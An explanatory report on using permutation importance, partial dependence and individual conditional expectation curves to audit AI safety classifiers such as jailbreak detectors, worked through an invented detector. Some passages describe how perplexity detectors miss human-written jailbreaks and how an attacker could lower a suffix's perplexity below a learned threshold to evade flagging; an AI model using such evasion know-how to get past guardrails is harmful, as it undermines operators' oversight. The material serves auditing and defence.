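# Feature importance and partial dependence for explaining AI safety classifiers

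## What is a safety classifier, and what would explain its predictions?

A safety classifier is a model that labels or scores a prompt, an answer or the record of a machine's actions for a safety-related property, such as harm, falsehood or failure. Developers place safety classifiers around large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. One classifier may block dangerous requests before they reach the language model, while another checks replies before they reach the user. Practitioners also call these classifiers guardrails or guard models.

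Feature importance and partial dependence are two ways of explaining what a classifier does. A feature is one named input, such as the length of a prompt. Feature importance measures how much the classifier relies on each feature. A partial dependence curve shows how the average prediction changes as one feature's value changes. Statisticians developed both methods for tables of data, well before guard models existed, and both work for any safety classifier whose inputs can be put in a table.

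Prompt classifiers check prompts for harmful requests and for jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model past its own safety training. Answer classifiers check answers for harmful or false content. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, requires separate verdicts on the prompt, the final response and the reasoning trace, which is the working text that some models write before they answer. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained small models to predict from the question alone whether a language model would answer correctly. Other classifiers use the log of an agent's run to estimate whether the run will fail. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line.

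### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers produce a score, often a probability between 0 and 1, and a rule then compares it with a threshold to make a decision. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide from the widely used Python library scikit-learn, compares these two steps to estimating the chance of rain and deciding whether to take an umbrella. The library's default threshold of 0.5 is often a poor choice. In the guide's example from an insurance company, the best threshold is about 0.02. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a guard for Bangla prompts that refuses those with an unsafe score of 0.43 or more. Operators who want to catch more unsafe prompts can use a second setting of 0.35. Prompts below the refusal threshold go to review if their classification is very uncertain.

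Guard models that are language models output a verdict instead of a score. *TWGuard* (2026) derives a score from the probability that the model assigns to the first token (a word or piece of a word) of its output. This matters for explanation because small changes in the input can change the score without changing the verdict.

Two rates describe a classifier's errors at a given threshold. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags:

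$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{harmful cases flagged}}{\text{all harmful cases}},\qquad \text{false positive rate}=\frac{\text{harmless cases flagged}}{\text{all harmless cases}}$$

Lowering the threshold flags more harmful inputs and more benign ones, so the two rates rise together. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) shows how much products differ in this trade-off. On high-risk medical questions, Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of the harmful ones, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of benign clinical questions, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. OpenAI's moderation service blocked almost no benign questions but only 46% of the harmful ones.

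Researchers use the AUROC to compare classifiers without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Among the predictors of right and wrong answers that Pacchiardi and colleagues tested, the better ones scored near 0.7 and most were close to chance. Even a carefully computed explanation of a classifier that barely beats chance gives little information about what makes answers false.

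### Named features, text and bare numbers

What an explanation can say depends on what goes into the classifier. Some detectors work from a short list of named features. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, built an early one from only two, the token count of a prompt and its perplexity. Perplexity measures how unlikely a language model finds a text. For a prompt $x$ of $t$ tokens it is

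$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Fluent English scores low, and the strings of gibberish that automated attacks append to a request score very high. Other named features are ratings: a person or a second model reads the prompt and grades it on some trait, such as how ethical the request is.

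Other classifiers take raw text, with words or short runs of words as their inputs. If "explosive" and "undetected" top a ranking of these inputs by importance, a reader can still see roughly what the classifier picks up. This ranking is harder to use than one of named features, because a vocabulary has many thousands of entries and a word's meaning depends on the words around it.

Some classifiers use inputs that nobody has named, such as embeddings and activations. An embedding turns a text into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, arranged so that similar texts get similar lists. Activations are the numbers that a language model computes internally while it processes a prompt. Even if a ranking correctly puts coordinate 2,817 on top, the reader doesn't learn what that coordinate means, and often it has no single meaning. Fomin (2026), a researcher at the security company Zenity,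 points out in *When Benchmarks Lie* that individual neurons tend to encode several unrelated concepts at once. He therefore passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses them as a much longer list of mostly zero entries, each of which should stand for one concept. People can then try to name an entry by looking at the prompts that activate it most. In his tests, the readable version performed worse on one language model (AUROC fell from 0.912 to 0.838 on unfamiliar datasets) but better on another.

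Naming a feature does not guarantee that people will understand it. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, argue from work in five fields that models are "only as interpretable as their features". In one project, social workers saw explanations of a risk score for child-welfare cases. A simple linear model computed the score from more than 400 features that people had chosen by hand. Most of the confusion and distrust came from the features, one of which read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". An ethics rating is also hard to interpret if the reader does not know who gave it or by what standard.

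### An invented detector

This report uses a hypothetical detector of harmful prompts, with invented numbers, to keep the arithmetic simple. The detector has five features and a dataset of 10,000 labelled prompts, 500 of them harmful.

| Feature | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Character count | Length of the prompt in characters | Many distinct whole numbers |
| Token count | Length of the prompt in tokens | Many distinct whole numbers; correlation of 0.9 with character count |
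| Perplexity | How unlikely a language model finds the prompt | Almost every prompt has its own value |
| Ethics rating | A grade for the request | 1 to 5 |
| Source ID | Where the prompt came from | 500 distinct codes |

Harmful prompts are rare here, as they are in most real traffic, so even a low false positive rate can make many of the detector's flags wrong. Suppose the detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It then flags 450 of the 500 harmful prompts and 475 of the 9,500 harmless ones, so more than half of its flags are false alarms.

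### How tree models turn features into a score

Tables like this one suit models made of decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests, each on one feature. A prompt starts at the top, where the test might be whether its perplexity exceeds 1,000. If it does, the next test might be whether the prompt has more than 40 tokens. The path ends at a leaf, and the score is the share of training prompts at that leaf that were harmful. If 60 training prompts ended there and 54 were harmful, the score is 0.9. Training builds the tree from the top down. At each point the algorithm tries the available features and cut-off values, keeps the split that best separates harmful from harmless prompts, and repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups. It never revises an earlier split. A tree that grows deep enough will fit chance patterns in its training data, which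 is why people seldom use one alone.

A random forest scores a prompt by averaging the scores of many decision trees, typically hundreds. To make the trees differ, the algorithm trains each one on its own random resample of the data, drawing 10,000 times with replacement from the 10,000 prompts, so some prompts appear several times and about a third don't appear at all. It also restricts each split to a random subset of the features, perhaps two of the five. Each tree makes some errors by chance, and because the trees differ, many of these errors cancel in the average.

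A gradient-boosted tree model adds up the outputs of many small trees. It starts with the same score for every prompt, based on the overall share of harmful ones. It then adds a small tree that predicts the errors of that score, another that predicts the remaining errors, and so on for hundreds of rounds. The errors are defined by the loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, and each new tree moves the predictions in the direction that reduces it. In a detector with two classes, the running total is usually in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If 5% of prompts are harmful, the total starts at about −2.94. If the trees add 4.0 for some prompt, its total ends at 1.06, which converts to a probability of harm of about 0.74.

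Alon and Kamfonas's gradient-boosted detector shows what trees gain from combining features. Some ordinary prompts had higher perplexity than the attacks, so a cut-off on perplexity alone could not separate the two. But many of these prompts were very short, whereas the attacks were long because of the text they append, so a tree can separate them with one test on perplexity and another on length.

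A person can read one small decision tree from top to bottom, but not 500 trees whose outputs are added together. The explanation methods are meant for models of that size.

### Explaining one prediction or the whole model

A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as why a detector flagged a particular prompt. A global explanation describes how the model behaves on average over a dataset. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) divides global explanations into feature importance, which ranks features by their relevance to the predictions, and feature effect, which describes how the prediction changes with a feature's value. Permutation importance is a measure of feature importance, calculated as the rise in the model's loss after shuffling one feature's values among the cases. Partial dependence describes a feature effect.

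Local and global explanations of the same model can differ considerably. Perplexity might determine the score for the few prompts that contain gibberish but hardly affect the rest. It would then rank low globally, even though it is the right explanation for one flagged prompt. A user appealing a block needs the local explanation, while a regulator asking what the product screens for needs the global one.

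The word "important" is also ambiguous. It can mean that this particular model uses a feature, that the feature carries information about the label in the data, or that the feature causes the outcome. A feature can be important in one of these senses and not in the others.

If the trained trees in the invented detector always split on character count to measure length, token count has no influence on any prediction, and a faithful explanation of the model must give it zero importance. But token count holds much of the same information as character count, so a model trained without character count would probably use token count instead. Fomin found similar redundancy in his classifier. He identified and removed 14 features that depended on particular datasets. The classifier had given these features large weights, but AUROC changed by only 0.1 percentage points because other features made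 up for the loss.

A feature can help predict an outcome without causing it. Molnar and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts tomorrow's weather from whether the ground is wet. Wet ground is a useful predictor because it reflects today's weather, but hosing down the street will not bring rain. Similarly, a prompt detector may use length as a feature, but padding a dangerous request with ten polite sentences changes its character count, and perhaps its score, without making the request any safer.

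### What an auditor is looking for

Someone deciding whether to trust a safety classifier first needs to know what it uses to make its predictions. The usual worry is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data for a reason that won't hold in deployment. For example, if the harmful examples came from a tool that writes long attacks, a classifier that relies on length will treat long prompts as dangerous and miss short dangerous ones. Alon and Kamfonas's detector caught nearly all the machine-made attacks in its test data but missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, whose perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text.

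A source identifier can cause a bigger problem. Developers often assemble training data from several collections, some containing only attacks and others only harmless prompts, so anything that reveals the collection also reveals the label. The invented detector's data comes from 500 sources, with an average of 20 prompts each. Suppose all 500 harmful prompts came from 25 sources that contained no harmless ones. A model could then label every prompt correctly from the source ID without learning anything about harm. Held-out data, the labelled cases kept out of training, would not expose the problem if it came from the same 500 sources.

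Fomin measured something close to this on 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. A simple classifier of activations reached an AUROC of 0.996 when every dataset appeared in both training and test data, and 0.912 when each test dataset was held out of training. A second classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the drop, and his removal experiment is a reason to be cautious about that explanation. But his data had no column for the source, so the second classifier Fomin trained must have found that information in the other inputs. An auditor who deletes the source ID from a detector, or finds it at the bottom of an importance ranking, therefore has not ruled out that the model can still identify the source of its prompts.

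## How does permutation importance measure what a classifier relies on?

Permutation importance measures how much worse a trained classifier performs when one of its features becomes useless. It requires a trained model, a table of labelled cases and a loss. It does not require retraining or access to the model's internals, so an auditor can apply it to any classifier that returns predictions for altered inputs. The procedure in scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* goes as follows:

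1. Compute the model's loss on the intact table.
2. Shuffle one column, such as the ethics rating, and leave the labels and all other columns in place.
3. Run the model on the altered table and compute the loss again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh shuffles and average the resulting losses.
5. Subtract the original loss from this average. The difference is the feature's importance.
6. Restore the column and move on to the next feature.

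As a formula, the importance of feature $j$ after $K$ shuffles is

$$I_j=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_{j,k}-L$$

where $L$ is the loss on the intact table and $L_{j,k}$ is the loss after the $k$-th shuffle of feature $j$. If the user chooses a measure for which higher is better, such as accuracy, the subtraction runs the other way.

After a shuffle, a request for bomb-making instructions may have the rating of 5 that belonged to a cake recipe, while its length and perplexity stay the same. The column still contains the same ratings, but they no longer provide any information about harm. Shuffling also breaks the column's links with the other features, which causes problems when features are correlated.

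The method takes little compute. Shuffling each of the invented detector's five features 30 times requires about 1.5 million predictions on its 10,000 prompts, which a tree model can make quickly. The spread of the 30 results shows how much the score depends on the random shuffle, but not how much it would change if the developers retrained the model.

### From random forests to any model

*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced permutation importance for random forests, where it needed no separate test data. Each tree trains on its own random resample of the data, which leaves out about a third of the cases, and these "out-of-bag" cases can be used to test that tree.

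Breiman shuffled a feature among each tree's out-of-bag cases and ran them through that tree. He then classified each case by a vote of the trees for which it was out-of-bag, and reported the percentage increase in the error rate. Later versions usually compute the increase tree by tree and average it, as in the formula that Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, give:

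$$\hat I_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[R(f_t,\tilde D_{t,j})-R(f_t,D_t)\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of trees, $D_t$ is the set of out-of-bag cases for tree $f_t$, $\tilde D_{t,j}$ is the same set with feature $j$ shuffled, and $R$ is the average loss.

In one of Breiman's examples, a random forest predicted the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on just one issue tripled the error rate. Breiman checked the result by training a new forest on that issue alone. Its error rate was 4.3%, about the same as with all 16.

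Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended the idea to any prediction model by shuffling the inputs of the whole model instead of those of each tree. They call their measure model reliance and define it as a ratio:

$$\text{MR}_j=\frac{\text{expected loss with feature } j \text{ switched}}{\text{expected loss on intact data}}$$

"Switched" means the value of feature $j$ comes from one randomly drawn case, while the label and all other features come from another. A ratio of 1 means switching leaves the loss unchanged, and a ratio of 2 means it doubles the loss. The ratio and the difference can give different impressions. If one detector's loss rises from 0.01 to 0.03 and another's from 0.20 to 0.22, both differences are 0.02, but the ratios are 3 and 1.1.

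A single random shuffle uses only a few of the possible pairings between cases. Fisher and colleagues instead average the loss over every pairing of one case's feature value with another case's remaining data:

$$\hat e_{\text{switch}}=\frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{a\neq b}L\left(y_b,\,f(x_{1,a},\,x_{2,b})\right)$$

In this formula, $x_1$ is the feature under study, $x_2$ stands for all the others, and $a$ and $b$ are the two cases in a pairing. Case $a$ supplies the feature's value, and case $b$ supplies the rest. The average never pairs a case with itself, because that would put intact data into the switched loss and bias it. The result no longer depends on a random shuffle, but it takes almost 100 million predictions for 10,000 prompts. To reduce the computation, Fisher and colleagues suggest splitting the data into two halves and swapping the feature's values between them, which takes only 10,000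 predictions.

### What the score equals in a linear model

For a linear model the importance has an exact value, which helps in interpreting the scores of more complicated models. Suppose a model predicts $f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_jx_j$, has been fitted by least squares and uses the squared error as its loss. Let $e_i$ be the error $y_i-f(x_i)$ on case $i$. If a shuffle replaces $x_{ij}$ with $x'_{ij}$, the new error is $e_i+\beta_j(x_{ij}-x'_{ij})$, and its square is

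$$e_i^2+2e_i\beta_j(x_{ij}-x'_{ij})+\beta_j^2(x_{ij}-x'_{ij})^2$$

The first term is the original loss, so it cancels when we subtract. The second averages to zero over cases and shuffles, because least squares leaves errors that average zero and are uncorrelated with every feature in the training data. The third remains. Two values drawn independently from the same column differ by a squared amount that averages twice the column's variance, so

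$$I_j=2\beta_j^2\,\text{Var}(x_j)$$

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, prove this result for least-squares models, though they state it as a sum over cases, not an average. The factor of 2 arises because shuffling discards the true value and also substitutes another that varies just as much. Replacing every value with the column's mean would add half as much loss.

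The formula combines the size of the coefficient with the spread of the feature. Suppose a linear detector lowers its harm score by 0.1 for each point of the ethics rating, and the ratings have a variance of 1. The importance is 2 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.02. If the same detector moves to a service where the ratings have a variance of 0.25, the importance falls to 0.005, as long as the errors stay uncorrelated with the rating, because the rating now varies too little to affect many predictions. An importance score therefore describes a model together with a dataset, and an auditor should compute it on prompts that resemble the traffic being audited.

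Unlike a raw coefficient, the score has the advantage of not depending on a feature's units. Measuring length in thousands of characters instead of characters multiplies the coefficient by 1,000 and divides the variance by a million, so the squared coefficient times the variance stays the same.

Gregorutti and colleagues show that the result extends to curved relationships. If the true relationship is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, and the model has learned it exactly, a feature's importance is twice the variance of its function's output. The proof depends on this additive form, and they doubt that a formula this simple exists without it.

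### Which metric to use when harm is rare

Whether a feature looks important can depend on the metric. Suppose the hypothetical detector runs at a stricter threshold and catches 400 of the 500 harmful prompts, with 190 false alarms among the 9,500 harmless ones. After we shuffle the ethics rating, it catches only 200, with the same number of false alarms.

| Measure | Intact data | Ethics rating shuffled |
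|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught | 400 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| False alarms | 190 | 190 |
| Accuracy | 97.1% | 95.1% |
| Recall | 80% | 40% |

The rating's importance is 2 percentage points when measured by accuracy and 40 when measured by recall. Shuffling the rating halves the number of harmful prompts the detector catches, but accuracy barely falls because only 5% of the prompts are harmful. Even a detector that flagged nothing would be 95% accurate on this data.

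Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix (2013) explain in *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests* why training a forest makes this worse. A forest trained on very unbalanced data assigns nearly every case to the common class and predicts the rare class only for unusual combinations of feature values. Shuffling a feature seldom creates such a combination, so cases from the common class stay correctly classified. Shuffling does destroy the combination in rare-class cases that the forest had classified correctly, but there are few of those, so the overall error rate rises only slightly even when the feature matters.

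They proposed measuring importance by the fall in AUROC instead of the rise in the error rate, which gives both classes equal weight. They tested this on simulated datasets with 15 features related to the outcome and 50 features of pure noise. With 500 cases, 1% of them in the rare class, importance based on the error rate separated the real features from the noise no better than chance, while the AUROC version could still tell them apart. With balanced classes, the two performed equally well. With 1,000 cases, neither got much worse until the rare class fell below 10%, which suggests that the number of rare cases matters as well as their share. However, the AUROC version does not fix the forest itself. If training on unbalanced data has produced trees that hardly ever predict harm, shuffling a feature can still do little to worsen their predictions.

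Measuring importance by recall alone can also mislead. Suppose shuffling perplexity left recall at 80% but raised false alarms from 190 to 950. Perplexity's importance for recall would be zero, although the detector would now block 10% of harmless prompts instead of 2%. An auditor who cares about a particular threshold should compute importance separately for recall and for the false positive rate, because AUROC covers all thresholds and can hide a change at the one the product uses.

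Metrics based on hard decisions also ignore any change in a score that does not cross the threshold. According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, Breiman and Adele Cutler abandoned the error rate in 2003 because it was too volatile when there were many features. They recommended the margin instead, which is the probability the model gives the true class minus the highest probability it gives any other class.

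The choice of metric can change which features appear important, even without rare classes. In scikit-learn's example, a linear model predicts the progress of diabetes. Four features have an importance more than two standard deviations above zero when the metric is $R^2$, the share of variance that the model explains. Only three do when the metric is percentage error, and the patient's sex is no longer among them.

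### Training data or held-out data

An analyst can shuffle a feature's values in either the training data or held-out data, and the two choices can produce different feature rankings. The difference comes from overfitting, in which a model learns patterns that exist only by chance in its training data.

Suppose character count carried no information about harm. A deep tree might still give a separate leaf to the three training prompts with exactly 1,211 characters because all three happened to be harmful. On the training data, this leaf is always right. Shuffling character count moves those three prompts out of the leaf and harmless ones in, so the loss rises and character count looks important. On held-out prompts, where a length of 1,211 characters has nothing to do with harm, the leaf is wrong about as often before the shuffle as after it, so the importance is close to zero.

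Held-out data suits an auditor who wants to know which features help the classifier with new prompts. The developers of ELI5, another Python library, point out that scores on the training data are still useful for inspecting the model. A feature that scores high on the training data and near zero on held-out data is a likely source of overfitting. Breiman's out-of-bag method avoids most of the problem because it scores each tree on cases left out of that tree's resample.

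Fisher and colleagues take a more favourable view of training data. They prove that if the class of possible models is simple enough relative to the number of cases, the estimate from the training data will probably be close to the true reliance for every model in the class. This condition is reasonable for a linear model with five features, but the result offers little assurance for a forest of deep trees, which can fit almost any set of training labels.

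A shortcut such as source ID has high permutation importance on both training and held-out data if they come from the same sources. The auditor can then see that the model relies on source ID, but not whether this reliance would help with prompts from other sources.

### Zero and negative scores

A score of zero means that the shuffle did not change the average loss. The simplest explanation is that the model ignores the feature, as the invented detector ignores token count if its trees always split on character count. But the model may also use the feature in a way that changes predictions without making them better or worse on average, so a zero on held-out data does not prove that the feature has no influence on who gets blocked. One can detect such influence by measuring how much the shuffle changes the predictions instead of the loss, an approach that Fisher and colleagues credit to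 Datta and colleagues (2016).

Every feature in a weak model gets a low importance score, because shuffling a feature can hardly make the model worse. Scikit-learn's guide warns that a feature with low importance for a bad model may be very important for a good one, and recommends checking the model's performance on held-out data before computing any importances.

A negative score means that the model did better with shuffled values than with real ones. Small negative values are usually noise, particularly when a dataset contains few harmful cases, and they should vary around zero over repeated shuffles and fresh samples. A large and stable negative value means that the model has the relationship the wrong way round for these data. The general formula that Fisher and colleagues derive for linear models makes this visible. For a model with one feature it reduces to

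$$\text{MR}=1+\frac{2\beta\,\text{Cov}(Y,X)}{\text{expected loss on intact data}}$$

The ratio falls below 1 whenever the coefficient $\beta$ and the covariance between feature and label have opposite signs. This could happen to a detector if harmful prompts were longer than average in its training data but shorter than average in deployment. Using length would then make its predictions worse. Fisher and colleagues note that when a model has a reliance below 1, there is often another model that ignores the feature and performs at least as well.

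### Why single scores do not add up

Importance scores can add up to more than a model's total performance, so they are not shares of it. In scikit-learn's diabetes example, the model has an $R^2$ of 0.356, but the scores of its four leading features (0.204, 0.176, 0.088 and 0.056) add up to 0.524. The factor of 2 in the linear formula explains how the sum can exceed the $R^2$. In a least-squares model with uncorrelated features, the scores would add up to exactly twice the $R^2$, because shuffling a feature lowers performance more than removing it does.

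Interactions add a second complication. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, as perplexity and length do in Alon and Kamfonas's detector. Suppose half of all prompts have high perplexity, half are long, and these properties are independent. Suppose also that a prompt is harmful only if it has both, and that the model has learned this rule perfectly.

Shuffling perplexity matters only for the long prompts. Half of these receive the wrong perplexity, so the error rate rises from 0 to 25%. Shuffling length also raises it to 25%. Shuffling both raises it to 37.5%, which is less than the 50% we get by adding the two separate increases. The sum is too high because the rule needs both features together, so each feature's score includes the damage to their combination, and adding the scores counts that damage twice.

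A feature's importance can come entirely from its interactions with other features. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a medical treatment that has no average effect because it helps some patients and harms others. A good model of the patients' outcomes still relies on knowing who received the treatment, and permutation importance reflects this. But the score doesn't show that the treatment's effect depends on the patient.

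An analyst can measure the importance of a group of features by shuffling their columns together, applying the same reordering to each. In a linear model with uncorrelated features, the group's score equals the sum of the features' individual scores. Hooker and Mentch point out that when features are correlated, no combination of individual scores can recover the group's score.

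## How do partial dependence and individual curves show the shape of an effect?

An importance score does not show whether high values of a feature raise or lower the predictions. In the linear detector of the previous section, the ethics rating would have the same importance if each point raised the harm score by 0.1 instead of lowering it, because the importance formula squares the coefficient.

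A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows the direction of a feature's effect and where in the feature's range the predictions change. Friedman (2001) introduced it in *Greedy Function Approximation*, which also presented his gradient boosting machine.

### Computing the curve

1. Choose some values of the feature, such as perplexities of 50, 500 and 5,000.
2. Give every case in the table the first of these values and leave its other features alone.
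3. Run the model on the altered cases and average its predictions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other values.
5. Plot the averages against the values.

As a formula, the partial dependence on feature $j$ at the value $v$ is

$$\text{PD}_j(v)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(v,\,x_{i,C})$$

where $x_{i,C}$ stands for case $i$'s values on all the other features. The labels do not appear in the formula, so the curve describes what the model predicts and not whether it is right.

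The table below works through the calculation for four prompts and invented scores.

| Prompt | Actual perplexity | Score at 50 | Score at 500 | Score at 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short request for a cake recipe | 50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Long essay to proofread | 50 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Question about picking locks | 500 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Bomb-making request with gibberish appended | 5,000 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
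| **Average (the PDP)** | | **0.24** | **0.26** | **0.46** |

Only four of the twelve scores are for prompts with their real perplexity. The other eight are for combinations the calculation created. When features are correlated, some of these combinations may never occur in real prompts, which can distort the curve.

By default, scikit-learn's *sklearn.inspection.partial_dependence* uses 100 values between the feature's 5th and 95th percentiles. For the invented detector's 10,000 prompts, this takes a million predictions per feature. The percentile limits matter more for safety work than the number of predictions does. If gibberish attacks make up 3% of the prompts and have the highest perplexities, the default curve ends below the perplexities of all these attacks.

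Friedman also described a shortcut for trees that needs no pass over the data. At a split on the feature under study, the calculation follows the branch that fits the chosen value. At any other split, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. Suppose the feature is perplexity, the chosen value is 5,000, and the tree first splits prompts by length. At that perplexity, the branch for long prompts (30% of the training data) gives a score of 0.9 and the branch for short prompts gives 0.1. The partial dependence is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. According to scikit-learn's *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, the library uses this method by default for the tree models that support it. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) warn in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that the method only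 approximates the average, and that with correlated features the error may remain however much data there is.

### Direction, thresholds and plateaus

In the table, the average score rises by only 0.02 between perplexities of 50 and 500, but by 0.20 between 500 and 5,000. An importance score for perplexity doesn't show where the score rises. Averages at more perplexity values would locate the rise more precisely. Suppose the full curve is flat except for a jump at 1,000. An attacker who rewrites a gibberish suffix to lower its perplexity from 5,000 to 2,000 would then barely reduce the score on average, while lowering it below 1,000 would remove the whole increase.

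Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, found a threshold of this kind in data on 506 areas around Boston. Predicted house prices hardly changed with air pollution until nitrogen oxides reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, then dropped. The original study of these data had assumed a smooth relationship. Zhao and Hastie trained three kinds of model, and one behaved oddly just below the threshold, which is a good reason to compare the curves of several models before drawing conclusions about the data.

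Tree models produce stepped curves because each split causes a sudden change in the prediction. Friedman points out that nothing in boosting forces these steps to form a smooth line, so a generally smooth curve suggests that the underlying pattern is smooth. A plateau at either end of the curve is weaker evidence, because a tree has no splits beyond the range of its training data and its predictions stay constant there whatever the true pattern is. Friedman's plots mark the deciles of the feature along the bottom, so readers can see how much data lies under each part of the curve.

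Partial dependence keeps the same mix of ethics ratings at every point on the curve, so the curve is flat for a detector that ignores perplexity. Friedman rejected averaging the predictions of only those prompts that really have a perplexity near 5,000, because the result mixes in the effects of other features. If prompts with high perplexity also tend to have low ethics ratings, their average score will be high even if the detector ignores perplexity.

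### Probabilities, log-odds and the flagging threshold

The shape of a curve depends on whether the predictions are expressed as probabilities or log-odds. When perplexity goes from 50 to 5,000, the recipe request's predicted probability of harm rises from 2% to 10% and the lock-picking question's from 20% to 30%, so the effects look similar. In log-odds, the recipe request's score rises by 1.7 and the lock-picking question's by only 0.5, because the first change multiplies the odds of harm by more than five and the second less than doubles them.

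For classifiers, Friedman plotted partial dependence on the log scale, where boosting sums the trees' outputs. This scale is useful for seeing how the trees use a feature. Probabilities are easier to compare with a threshold, but they compress effects near 0 and 1, so a feature with a linear effect in log-odds can appear to level off.

Suppose the detector flags every prompt with a score of 0.5 or more. High perplexity alone would get the essay flagged, because its score goes from 0.04 to 0.56, even though the average in the table never reaches 0.5. The bomb-making request's score also rises, from 0.70 to 0.88, but it is flagged either way. An auditor can apply the same procedure to the flags instead of the scores and plot the share of prompts flagged at each perplexity value, which here is 25%, 25% and 50%.

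A software default can also put a curve on the wrong side of a threshold. For some gradient-boosted models, scikit-learn's tree shortcut leaves out the starting value of the running total, which shifts the whole curve by a constant without changing its shape. The invented detector's starting value would be −2.94 in log-odds, so a point with a true average of −2 would appear at 0.94, above the 0 that corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

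### One curve for each prompt

In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed plotting each case's curve separately and named these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. Each row of scores in the table above is an ICE curve with three points, and the PDP is the average of the rows.

If a feature does not interact with any other, all its ICE curves have the same shape and differ only in height, so the PDP represents every case well. Hooker and Mentch show that in a linear model, the curves are parallel straight lines whose slope is the feature's coefficient. Curves with different shapes indicate an interaction.

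Whether ICE curves are parallel also depends on the scale used to plot the model's output. Suppose high perplexity adds 2 to the log-odds of every prompt, so there is no interaction on that scale. A prompt that starts at −4 goes from a probability of 0.02 to 0.12, and one that starts at −1 goes from 0.27 to 0.73. Their curves are parallel in log-odds but not in probabilities. Someone looking for interactions in a boosted detector should therefore plot log-odds first.

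### When the average hides opposite effects

In a hypothetical version of the detector, half of the prompts are long, and perplexity has opposite effects on long and short prompts. High perplexity in a long prompt suggests an appended attack string. In short prompts, it mostly comes from typing errors and unusual names, while the harmful requests are fluent.

| Perplexity | Score of long prompts | Score of short prompts | Average (the PDP) |
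|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5,000 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The PDP is a flat line at 0.40, although perplexity determines whether each prompt crosses the threshold of 0.5. The ICE curves show this because half of them rise and half fall, crossing at a perplexity of 500. If the detector predicts well, shuffling perplexity will make its predictions much worse. High permutation importance with a flat PDP is therefore a good reason to look at the ICE curves.

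The flat line also depends on the mix of prompts. On a service where 80% of prompts are long, the same detector's PDP rises from 0.22 to 0.58. Where 80% are short, it falls from 0.58 to 0.22.

Goldstein and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 1,000 simulated cases from the equation

$$Y=0.2X_1-5X_2+10X_2\,\mathbb{1}(X_3\ge 0)+\text{noise}$$

where the three features vary independently between −1 and 1, and $\mathbb{1}(X_3\ge 0)$ equals 1 when $X_3$ is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. The slope of $X_2$ is −5 in one half of the cases and +5 in the other, so the slopes cancel. They trained gradient-boosted trees on these data. The PDP for $X_2$ was nearly flat, while the ICE curves formed a clear cross.

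They found the same pattern in a clinical trial with 156 depressed patients who received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The PDP for treatment was flat, but the model predicted that switching treatment would raise or lower individual patients' depression scores by up to 3 points. The full spread of these predicted changes was almost 20% of the range of observed scores. The model generally predicted better outcomes with therapy for married patients and with the drug for unmarried ones.

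### Making individual curves readable

Thousands of ICE curves on one plot are hard to read. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) describes this as the "spaghetti plot" problem and points out that ICE provides no single summary of the curves. Plotting a random sample of them helps. So does centring, which subtracts each curve's value at a reference point $v^*$:

$$\text{ICE}^{\text{cent}}_i(v)=f(v,\,x_{i,C})-f(v^*,\,x_{i,C})$$

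Centring makes all the curves start from zero, so only the changes remain. If we centre the first table at a perplexity of 50, the four prompts end at 0.08, 0.52, 0.10 and 0.18. The essay now stands out, whereas in the raw scores the bomb-making request stands out because its score is high throughout. Goldstein and colleagues recommend using the feature's minimum or maximum as the reference point.

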